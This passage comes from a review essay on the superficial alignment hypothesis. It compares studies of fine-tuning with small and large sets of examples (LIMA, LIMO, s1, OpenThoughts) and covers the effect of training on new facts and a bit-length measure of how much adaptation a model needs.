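The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the upward trend. With about half a dozen training sizes, it is hard to distinguish a power law with a large $b$ from a rule in which each doubling of the data adds a fixed number of points. Every run lasted three epochs, so models with more data also trained for longer, as in Ivison and colleagues' study. At the batch sizes that Raghavendra and colleagues used for their smaller models, 100 examples gave 150 parameter updates and 7,500 gave about 1,400.

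### Format errors and reasoning errors

To see why answers were wrong, the researchers also had GPT-4o check each incorrect answer from Llama-3 models trained on no examples, 100, 1,000 or the full set. It checked separately for errors of format, reasoning and, in mathematics, calculation. The expected format was a series of sub-questions with answers, followed by the final answer. Format errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling.

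This supports the LIMA team's claim that a model can learn a style from very few examples, but it counts against their claim that style is nearly all there is to learn. The paper also reports that total mistakes track reasoning errors more closely than format errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93 for Llama-3-8B in mathematics), but this is weak evidence against the second claim. Once a model has mastered the format, a wrong answer almost has to contain an error of reasoning or calculation, so total mistakes and reasoning errors will fall together.

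### When the judge prefers the wrong answer

Raghavendra and colleagues then trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's thousand examples and others on a thousand examples from a single task. GPT-4o compared the answers using the LIMA paper's judging prompt.

| | LIMA-trained | Task-trained |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School mathematics, preferred by the judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |
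| Two-step questions, correct | 21% | 36% |
| Two-step questions, preferred by the judge | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the LIMA-trained model won 84.4% of the comparisons, although it was only a third as accurate as the other model. Only 14.7% of its answers were right, so if the judge saw the same answers that the researchers scored, the model won with a wrong answer on at least 70% of the problems. The judge must then have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the problems. On the two-step questions, the judge did not favor the less accurate model. The risk of favoring the less accurate model seems greatest when one model writes like a chatbot and the other gives terse working.

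Training for only three epochs probably isn't the main problem, although the LIMA team trained for up to fifteen. Three epochs in batches of 8 make 375 updates, and the LIMA team picked a version of their model saved after roughly 160 to 310. Scoring could account for some of the gap, since GSM8K solutions mark the final answer with four hash marks, and a program that searches for those marks would miss correct answers without them.

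A more serious objection is that the comparison favours the task-trained model. Its thousand examples came from the same benchmark as the test, so its training covered both the kind of problem and the expected working. The result shows that LIMA's examples are a poor way to get good mathematics out of Llama-3-8B, but it does not show whether the benchmark examples taught the model new skill or brought out skill it already had.

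Other evidence points mainly to the elicitation of abilities the model already has. Fei and colleagues more than quadrupled Llama-2-70B's GSM8K score without changing its weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, whose version of the hypothesis does not require gains to level off early, tried several ways of adapting Olmo3-7B to the same benchmark. Their best score was 67.6% when they started from the pretrained model and 1.1% when they started from a copy with random weights. Pretraining evidently supplies most of what these problems require, though fine-tuning may still add something.

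### Teaching new facts

Facts newer than a model's pretraining data offer a cleaner test, because the model can't have learned them in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues built Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ends. Each event has a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus). They compared the base model with one already fine-tuned on two-step questions about older facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

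| How the model received the news | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Tuned, direct | Tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| The event's description in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The direct scores after fine-tuning mostly measure memorisation, because the models trained on those questions. The two-step scores are more informative and show that fine-tuning can add usable facts. This contradicts the paper's version of the hypothesis, in which knowledge comes "entirely" from pretraining, but not necessarily the LIMA team's, which says "almost entirely".

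The table only partly supports the paper's other conclusion, that reasoning training helps a model absorb new facts. Fine-tuning on the events raised the two-step score by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the tuned one, a negligible difference with 100 questions. The tuned model was much better at using a description in the prompt, which raised its score by 44 points, compared with 22 for the base model. It also answered 32 direct questions correctly before receiving any news. Its training data contained nothing recent, so it was presumably guessing well or using facts that had been included despite the cutoff.

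Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also damage its knowledge of old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They asked the base model each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. When asked where Benedict is, for example, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, the correct answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts.

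The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked when it had learned most of the known facts in its training set but few of the unknown ones, and then fell. A simple linear formula described the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the number of known facts the model has learned so far, as a share of the whole training set, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by $8.3 \times 0.5$, or about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end of training.

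When the training set consisted entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on facts that the base model had reliably known fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between the best stopping point and the end of training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

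The best stopping point came after 5 to 10 epochs, the same range from which the LIMA team manually chose their model. The two experiments are too different for the match to be strong evidence, but it suggests caution about training for many epochs on expert answers, because some will contain facts that the base model doesn't know.

Gekhman and colleagues agree with the LIMA team that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, but they reject the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style. All their training sets had the same question-and-answer format, yet the choice of facts changed how well the model used what it knew. Training on facts that the base model sometimes got right gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for facts it always got right. Another experiment taught the model when to decline a question, which is hard to describe as a format. After they replaced the training answers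 to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model declined about 41% of test questions. Its wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, and its correct answers fell from 43% to 36%.

The study used one model and short answers, so its numbers may not carry over to assistants that write long answers. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, ran similar tests on five Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, with a single pass through the data. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples and was up to 14 points lower with 1,920. Llama-3-8B scored 45.5% after training on 1,920 facts that the base model had always got wrong, compared with 57.5% for facts that it had got right between a quarter and half of the time. Undoing up to 90% of the parameter changes did no harm and sometimes improved accuracy.

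Models can therefore recall facts better after fine-tuning on fewer examples, as Kirstain and colleagues had found with T5. But stopping early may not be enough to prevent the decline, since these models got worse within one epoch. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible mechanism, in which learning a new fact makes the words of the answer more likely even in unrelated contexts. It also cautions that earlier studies mostly mixed different types of knowledge in training, which makes it hard to separate the effects of each type.

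### Fine-tuning on millions of examples

Developers now fine-tune on far larger sets than LIMA's, and at that scale fine-tuning can teach skills. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) trained models without pretraining on 3.2 million worked mathematics problems or 2.6 million programming ones. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 43% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model without pretraining scored 74.4% on MATH-500, another mathematics test, while a pretrained model with the same fine-tuning scored 90.1%.

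These models had no existing skill to elicit, so they must have learned it from the fine-tuning data. Not every gain from fine-tuning, then, comes from bringing out something already there. But the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning at LIMA's scale, because the mathematics set was about 3,000 times as large. It also doesn't show that a pretrained model would learn the same things from the same data, since a pretrained model may already know many of them.

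In competitive programming, large fine-tuning sets still bring large gains. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning of the model Nano-CC for three epochs of 1.2 million examples each. Its score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest problems, rose from 17.6% to 70.7%, with most of the gain in the first epoch. In competition mathematics, however, the LIMO and s1 projects reported strong results with only about a thousand examples.

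Ultra-CC, a larger and stronger starting model, needed much less fine-tuning. It scored 72.6% on the same test before this fine-tuning and 74.5% after one pass through about 478,000 examples. At that point it outperformed the finished Nano-CC on all three of the paper's contest benchmarks, even though Nano-CC had also been through reinforcement learning.

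## Reasoning learned from about a thousand examples

In early 2025, two groups tested the less-is-more claim on competition mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 worked problems. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 817. This is a different Ye from the one who studied factual recall. Two LIMA authors also contributed to these papers, Luke Zettlemoyer to *s1* and Pengfei Liu to *LIMO*.

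Both groups started from the assistant Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained it on reasoning traces, which are long solutions where the writer, usually another model, tries an approach, checks it and goes back if it fails. The main tests were AIME 2024, a school contest with only 30 problems, and MATH500, an easier set of 500. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of a few points on that test is weak evidence.

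### From millions of problems to hundreds

Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems. They discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only problems that stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often got wrong. They sampled from these to cover different branches of mathematics. For solutions, they collected official answers, work by human experts and the output of several models, and dropped any with a wrong final answer. They then read the remaining solutions together and decided that the good ones shared clear organisation, fuller explanation at the difficult steps and very frequent checking. They chose solutions with those features.

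Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including old AIME papers and a Stanford doctoral examination in probability. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model wrote a reasoning trace for each. After removing failed and badly formatted examples, the researchers took 384 from sources they trusted. They chose the rest from questions that neither the 7-billion nor the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant could answer. For each pick, they chose a subject at random and drew a question from it, favoring long traces. They didn't require Gemini's answers to be correct, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the final thousand to be right.

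The table gives each group's own results, in percent.

| Study | Data added to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | None | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| LIMO | 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| LIMO | 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| LIMO | 817 selected | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| s1 | None | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 |
| s1 | 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 |
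| s1 | 1,000 selected | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| s1 | All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 |

LIMO and s1 report different AIME scores for the same starting model, probably because the LIMO score is an average over 16 randomly sampled answers per problem, while the s1 score uses one answer per problem, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step.

LIMO's abstract presents its AIME result as a rise from 6.5% to 57.1%, but 6.5% is the starting model's score after training on NuminaMath, which made it worse. The gain over the starting model itself was still very large, at 40.6 points. The abstract also reports an average improvement of 40.5 points over ten benchmarks, again measured against the NuminaMath model. The average gain over the starting model was 22.9 points.

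The kind of solution seems to matter more than the number of solutions. NuminaMath has conventional step-by-step solutions, while the OpenThoughts set has long traces from DeepSeek-R1. Training on OpenThoughts gave an AIME score about 44 points higher than training on NuminaMath. LIMO's hand-picked set scored only about seven points higher than OpenThoughts, a difference of two problems. LIMO's lead over OpenThoughts is wider on MATH500, but it is odd that the OpenThoughts model solved half of the AIME problems and barely improved on this easier test. When LIMO's long outputs ended in repetition, Ye and colleagues extracted the most likely final answer from the text. If they did this only for LIMO, the comparison favours it.

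In the s1 experiments, training on random examples produced nearly three-quarters of the selected set's gain on MATH500 but less than half of its gain on AIME, so careful selection helped mainly with the harder problems. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that training on the whole pool brings no substantial further gain. But their 95% interval for the AIME difference runs from 13 points worse than the selected thousand to 20 points better, so this 30-problem test doesn't rule out a large benefit from more data. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter model, which learned from 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME. Its examples came from a different teacher, which may explain some of its lead over the s1 model.

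These scores are now mainly of historical interest because neither MATH500 nor AIME 2024 distinguishes between the best current models. DeepSeek-R1 had already scored 97.3% on MATH500 in January 2025.

### What longer thinking added to s1

s1 reached its headline score of 56.7% on AIME with the help of budget forcing, a technique that involves no training. A reasoning model marks the end of its thinking with a special token before it gives an answer. The researchers stop the model from producing that token and add the word "Wait", so it continues reasoning. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got three.

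| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| With budget forcing as well | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. On AIME, the fine-tuned model solved seven more problems than the starting model, and it solved another two with budget forcing. The benefit of budget forcing levelled off after the researchers made the model continue about six times, and the model sometimes fell into loops.

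Most of the improvement thus came from fine-tuning, which works partly by making the model think for longer when it answers. Extra computation alone did not have the same effect. The starting model still did worse than s1 when the researchers drew up to 64 answers per problem and took the most common one. The examples seem to have taught the model how to use the extra time. Since nearly half of the examples reach a wrong answer, the model was probably learning the procedure more than the mathematics. The researchers also explain it this way, suggesting that the model had seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that fine-tuning "activates" it. They compare this with the superficial alignment hypothesis.

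### LIMO's two conditions

Ye and colleagues turned this idea into a hypothesis with two conditions. The model must already have the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the examples must show in detail how to use that knowledge. They argue that if both conditions hold, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on how hard the task is.

To test the second condition, LIMO sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades and trained models on each. Models trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than models trained on the worst. However, the grades partly measure length, because the worst solutions list a few steps with little explanation and the best include checks throughout.

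In another experiment, the team used DeepSeek-R1 for all the solutions and varied the difficulty of the problems. Training on 500 past AIME problems gave a score of 51.5% on AIME 2024, 16 points more than training on 500 easy problems, though even the easy ones roughly doubled the starting model's score. The past AIME problems also came within six points of the set the team had selected from tens of millions of problems. As with choosing Alpaca's longest responses, a simple rule achieved most of what careful selection did, although past AIME problems naturally resemble new ones.

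The first condition explains why this might not have worked in 2023. Ye and colleagues count 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone in Llama 3's pretraining, twice as many as in Llama 2's entire corpus. They also trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model.

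This is strong evidence that the starting model matters, but testing the hypothesis requires a measure of the model's knowledge that doesn't depend on the result. Otherwise, any failure of a small set can be blamed on missing knowledge, and no experiment could count against the hypothesis. The two Qwen models also differ in their post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining.

### Seventy-eight examples of agent work

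*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which also has Pengfei Liu as its last author, made the claim for agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 programming and research tasks, repeating each one until it succeeded, and recorded all of the model's inputs, outputs and actions. The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model, on these recordings. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten multi-part tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning it instead on 10,000 examples from an existing coding-agent dataset gave a score of 47.8%.

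This set has few examples, but they are long. The recordings average 42,400 tokens and total about 3.3 million, nearly five times as many as LIMA's thousand responses. GLM-4.5 was also already a finished assistant designed for agent work.

The gain was much smaller outside AgencyBench. On seven other measures of coding and tool use, the average with the tools available rose only from 42.1% to 45.6%. The paper's average shows a larger gain, but it includes AgencyBench. Without the tools, the reported average rose from 48.7% to 50.0%. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their queries with a five-part request to build the board game Gomoku, and one of AgencyBench's ten tasks is to build Gomoku with much the same features. If that request was among the 78 training examples, the benchmark was not an independent test.

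### More examples or more passes

The best evidence that reasoning benefits from large training sets comes from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project to build open data for reasoning models. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, mostly fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. Scores rose as they enlarged the set from 316 examples to 31,600, so they scaled the best recipe up to 1.2 million. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 90.0% on MATH500. On AIME, it beat LIMO and s1, which are more than four times its size.

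Guha and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on LIMO's data and on an improved version of the s1 set. Both resulting models did worse than the one trained on the OpenThoughts data on newer tests of mathematics, coding and science. This suggests that the small sets had not brought out everything the model could do, at least at that size.

Some of their findings conflict with the usual advice about careful curation.

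- Taking questions from the best one or two sources worked better than mixing many. For coding questions, two sources averaged 41.3% over all the tests and sixteen averaged 36.4%.
- None of the methods for removing bad answers clearly improved on keeping them all.
- Having the teacher model write 16 answers to each question was a good way to enlarge the set, even though it added no new questions.
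- QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on several of the tests.

Selecting questions by difficulty, or by the length of a model's answers to them, helped by 4 to 6 points over random selection, which agrees with LIMO and s1. So LIMA's advice about quality seems to apply more to the choice of questions than to the correctness of answers, and its advice about diversity is less well supported for reasoning.

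A larger training set usually means more training as well as more variety. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* by giving every model 51,200 parameter updates, each on a single example. Some models were trained once on each of 51,200 examples, and others were trained many times on a few hundred. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, in percent.

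| Examples × passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 6,400 × 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 × 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 800 × 64 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 400 × 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Training Olmo3-7B for 128 passes over 400 examples gave more than twice the accuracy of training it for one pass over 51,200 examples. The researchers had tuned the learning rate for the large set, so the advantage of repetition isn't due to settings that favoured it. But the two Qwen models got worse after very many passes, and the smaller one got worse sooner.

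Much of the difference comes from whether the model finishes its answer, since an unfinished answer can't score. Olmo3 models trained for one pass over the data finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, while those trained for 32 passes finished 89%. Learning to stop thinking and answer is close to what Zhou and colleagues meant by format, and a few hundred examples may well be enough to teach it.

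In the same study, more data helped when the solutions came from a larger teacher model. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 16 passes in each case, 400 examples gave 26.1% and 1,600 gave 35.5%. With a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, the figures were 20.6% and 20.8%. A small set repeated often can beat a large one seen once, but a larger set of good solutions does better still if the model makes as many passes through it. This helps reconcile the results of LIMO and OpenThoughts. Kopiczko and colleagues also trained on solutions with wrong final answers and found no harm, which fits the s1 team's decision to keep such solutions.

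More recent work still favours small sets but reports smaller gains from selecting the examples. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough and that adding more sometimes hurts. In *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify hard problems from a model's loss on the first 100 tokens of a trace. Their method beat other ways of selecting data by at most 1.7%, so its main advantage is that it needs less computation.

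### What the starting model has already seen

LIMA's thousand examples turned a base model into an assistant, but LIMO and s1 started with a Qwen2.5 model that was already an assistant. Its developers had trained it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) describes. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) puts the number of post-training examples in the millions, to which LIMO added 817. The result shows how few additional examples it takes to turn a well-trained assistant into a reasoning model, which is a narrower claim than LIMA's.

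The size of the starting model also matters. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that a small number of long examples got Qwen2.5-32B to reason at length, but the same data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score and barely improved the 14-billion-parameter model's. Even the largest model was sensitive to the learning rate. Trained on 50 examples, it solved 19.3% of competition problems at the best rate and less than half as many at rates ten times higher or lower.

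A model labelled "base" may still show the effects of earlier instruction data. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B-Base with its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning both on the same coding data. The base model ended up 17.67% behind, so the earlier post-training still helped considerably. But the base model already answered coding problems in its own format, much as an assistant would. For the Math variant of Qwen2.5, continued pretraining included synthetic data from an earlier Qwen mathematics assistant.

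To measure the effect of such data, researchers have to control the pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. They trained one model only on general text, mathematics and code. For the others, a fifth of the mixture was worked questions and answers of the kind developers use for fine-tuning. The collections of these included OpenThoughts, which has 1.2 million examples. The researchers then put all the models through supervised fine-tuning on 4.8 million reasoning examples, and used reinforcement learning in a final stage.

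The models that had seen reasoning data in pretraining stayed ahead, and by the end of post-training they led by 19% on difficult benchmarks. The other model did not catch up even with more fine-tuning. This supports the LIMA team's view that pretraining matters most, but here the pretraining data included examples much like those used in post-training. Timing may not fully explain the lead, since the 200 billion tokens of reasoning data used in pretraining were probably far more than the fine-tuning sets contained.

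Akter and colleagues also found that adding a small amount of high-quality reasoning data to a diverse pretraining mixture made little immediate difference, but that the resulting model was 4% better after the same fine-tuning. Two base models can therefore seem equally capable and still respond differently to the same examples. Adding fine-tuning data indiscriminately did not help on average and lowered mathematics scores by 5%, while a high-quality addition of just 0.4% improved results.

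Whether a thousand examples suffice therefore depends on how far the starting model is from the goal. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find the same dependence with their measure, as post-trained models need much shorter programs than pretrained ones to reach the same performance. If a developer has already put millions of worked problems into pretraining, a thousand more may be enough, but the result then rests on millions of examples. The last thousand would still mostly elicit what the model had already learned, but it could have learned it from instruction data classed as pretraining data.

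## A formal definition: how many bits adaptation takes

The number of training examples is a crude measure of how much training a model needed. LIMI's 78 recordings contain several times as much text as LIMA's thousand responses, and counting examples gives no way to compare such training with a prompt or a small change to the weights. In a paper presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Vergara-Browne and colleagues put all of these on one scale by treating whatever adapts a model as a computer program and measuring the program's length in bits.

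### Tasks, scores and the shortest program

In their definition, a task $T$ has a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a scoring function $S(x, y)$ that rates output $y$ for input $x$. For school mathematics, an input might ask how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, and $S$ gives 1 to "five" and 0 to a wrong answer. The score of a program $P$ is its average over inputs drawn from $p$:

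$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[S(x, P(x))]$$

The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

This extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to tasks that have endless possible inputs and that a program may solve imperfectly. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems is presumably very long, because it needs some way to understand English as well as to plan and calculate. It can be much shorter if it has access to a language model with weights $\theta$. Writing $P_\theta$ for a program with that access, the conditional complexity is

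$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

A model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$, meaning that a program of at most $b$ bits gets it to a score of $\delta$. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a pretrained model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest, with $b$ relatively small and $\delta$ relatively high. The researchers see no principled way to choose one pair of values, so they report the whole trade-off as a Pareto curve. For each program on the curve, they found no other that was both shorter and higher-scoring.

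### Prompts, examples and weights as programs

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and don't count the code of its libraries. They count the script and any file it needs, which can take three forms:

- A compressed prompt, which the program puts before each question. The prompts contain a few examples, and in the versions based on URIAL also an explanation of the task.
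- Compressed training examples. The program fine-tunes the model on them before it answers any questions.
- Trained weights, either for a small add-on to the model or for the whole model.

They compress text with arithmetic coding, which uses the model's own predictions. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual first token, divides that part in the same way for the second token, and so on. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final interval has a width of 1/64, and a number inside it takes about 6 bits to write down. Anyone with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text. In general, a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits.

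To decode training examples, the program decodes a batch, trains the model on it and uses the updated model to decode the next one. The encoder makes the same updates, so both use the same probabilities. The size of the file is therefore the total loss on the examples, with each example's loss measured just before the model trains on it.

Zhou and colleagues put the LIMA training set at about 750,000 tokens. At an assumed 2 bits per token, that is 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes. LLaMA's 65 billion weights take up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, nearly 700,000 times as much. Training for 15 epochs instead of one adds almost nothing to the program's length, because the program can reuse the text it has already decoded. Recording which saved model the team chose adds less than 3 bits if they chose among six.

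### From half a kilobyte to six gigabytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Without adaptation, the pretrained versions solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The table gives some of the programs the researchers found for the pretrained models. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

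| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3 megabytes) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

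A program of half a kilobyte was enough to bring Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Gaining another six points required a program about 275 times as long, and even the largest programs did not do substantially better. In translation, Olmo3-7B scored 22.6 BLEU before adaptation.

The shortest programs on the curves generally used prompts, medium-length ones used training examples, and the longest ones stored weights. The arguments for the hypothesis that had seemed separate are here different ways of finding short programs, and each works best at a different length.

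The researchers interpret these results as support for the hypothesis, since the models' pretraining data ran to terabytes. (They count pretraining text at 32 bits per token, without compression, and adaptation data after compression, so the contrast is somewhat exaggerated.)

The results are less favourable to LIMA's corollary that a rather small set of examples is enough. Olmo3-7B's best score on IFEval took about 17 times as many bits as the estimate for the whole LIMA set. A thousand examples might still produce an acceptable score, but probably not the best the base model could reach.

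The developers' own post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) improved performance little for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

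### Replies to earlier critics

Raghavendra and colleagues objected that scores keep rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a higher score may require more information than a lower one, which is why complexity in their definition depends on $\delta$. A model can be easy to bring to 72% but very hard to bring to 95%. Their answer is fair, but they don't dispute the measurements, and a developer who needs 95% still needs the extra data.

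Chen and colleagues counted knowledge as superficial only if a correction to the output layer could recover it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also disagree with them, seeing no reason to limit "superficial" to what a linear layer can read out. On Olmo3-7B, training only the output layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. The programs were long because the correction needs a number for every pair of vocabulary token and hidden-state entry. With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 entries, that makes about 410 million numbers, or 820 megabytes at 16 bits each.

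This seems right if the question is how much information adaptation adds. But the output-layer test checked whether the base model had already computed the answer before its last layer. A short prompt can trigger a long computation in the deeper layers, so an ability may be superficial when measured in bits but not in Chen and colleagues' sense.

By the same reasoning, a fine-tuning update is still large after being compressed to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, the update takes 3 billion bits, whereas the GSM8K training set of 395,000 examples compresses to 30 million bits.

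### How loose the bounds are

No program can compute task complexity in general, so researchers can only find programs that work and report their lengths. Each length is an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find shorter ones by combining training examples with a few trained parameters, but this didn't improve the curve. They don't know whether the curve is already close to the true minimum or the method was poor.

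At least one of their bounds seems very loose. SmolLM3's plateau of 58.4% on GSM8K took 50 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes, which is about what its 3 billion weights occupy at 16 bits each, so the program contains an entire fine-tuned model. A program that stored the compressed training set and repeated the same training should arrive at the same weights using only about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes. The larger figure therefore reflects how the researchers stored the result more than how much the pretrained model lacked.

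Weight updates can be much shorter than the ones on these curves. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits, and a program can regenerate the random choice of parameters from a stored seed. The methods Vergara-Browne and colleagues used may therefore be the reason trained weights appear only at the long end of the curves.

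In the shortest programs, the script can account for most of the length. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits, so if the 4,358-bit program for Olmo3-32B is of this kind, its prompt takes up only 654 bits, about 82 bytes. Changing the programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but for programs this short, that amount could be larger than the differences between their lengths.

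The post-training data for both models included the GSM8K and IFEval training data, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the drop in complexity after post-training. A model already trained on similar examples needs little further adaptation to a test. As a check, the researchers also plot results for translation and for e-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

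The model they call pretrained is a version saved at the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3's developers then trained it on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training. Some of the drop may come from this intermediate training, which used about 85 times as many tokens as the 37.5 billion unique ones in post-training.

### Short programs that took a lot of training

A program's length leaves out the work of finding it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give an extreme example. They adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts to

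$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which different layers can share. Training 13 of these numbers with reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. However, another table in the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2%, so the true gain may be only a few points. The gains were larger on harder tests such as AMC23, a set of competition problems, where the score rose from 30.0% to 54.5%.

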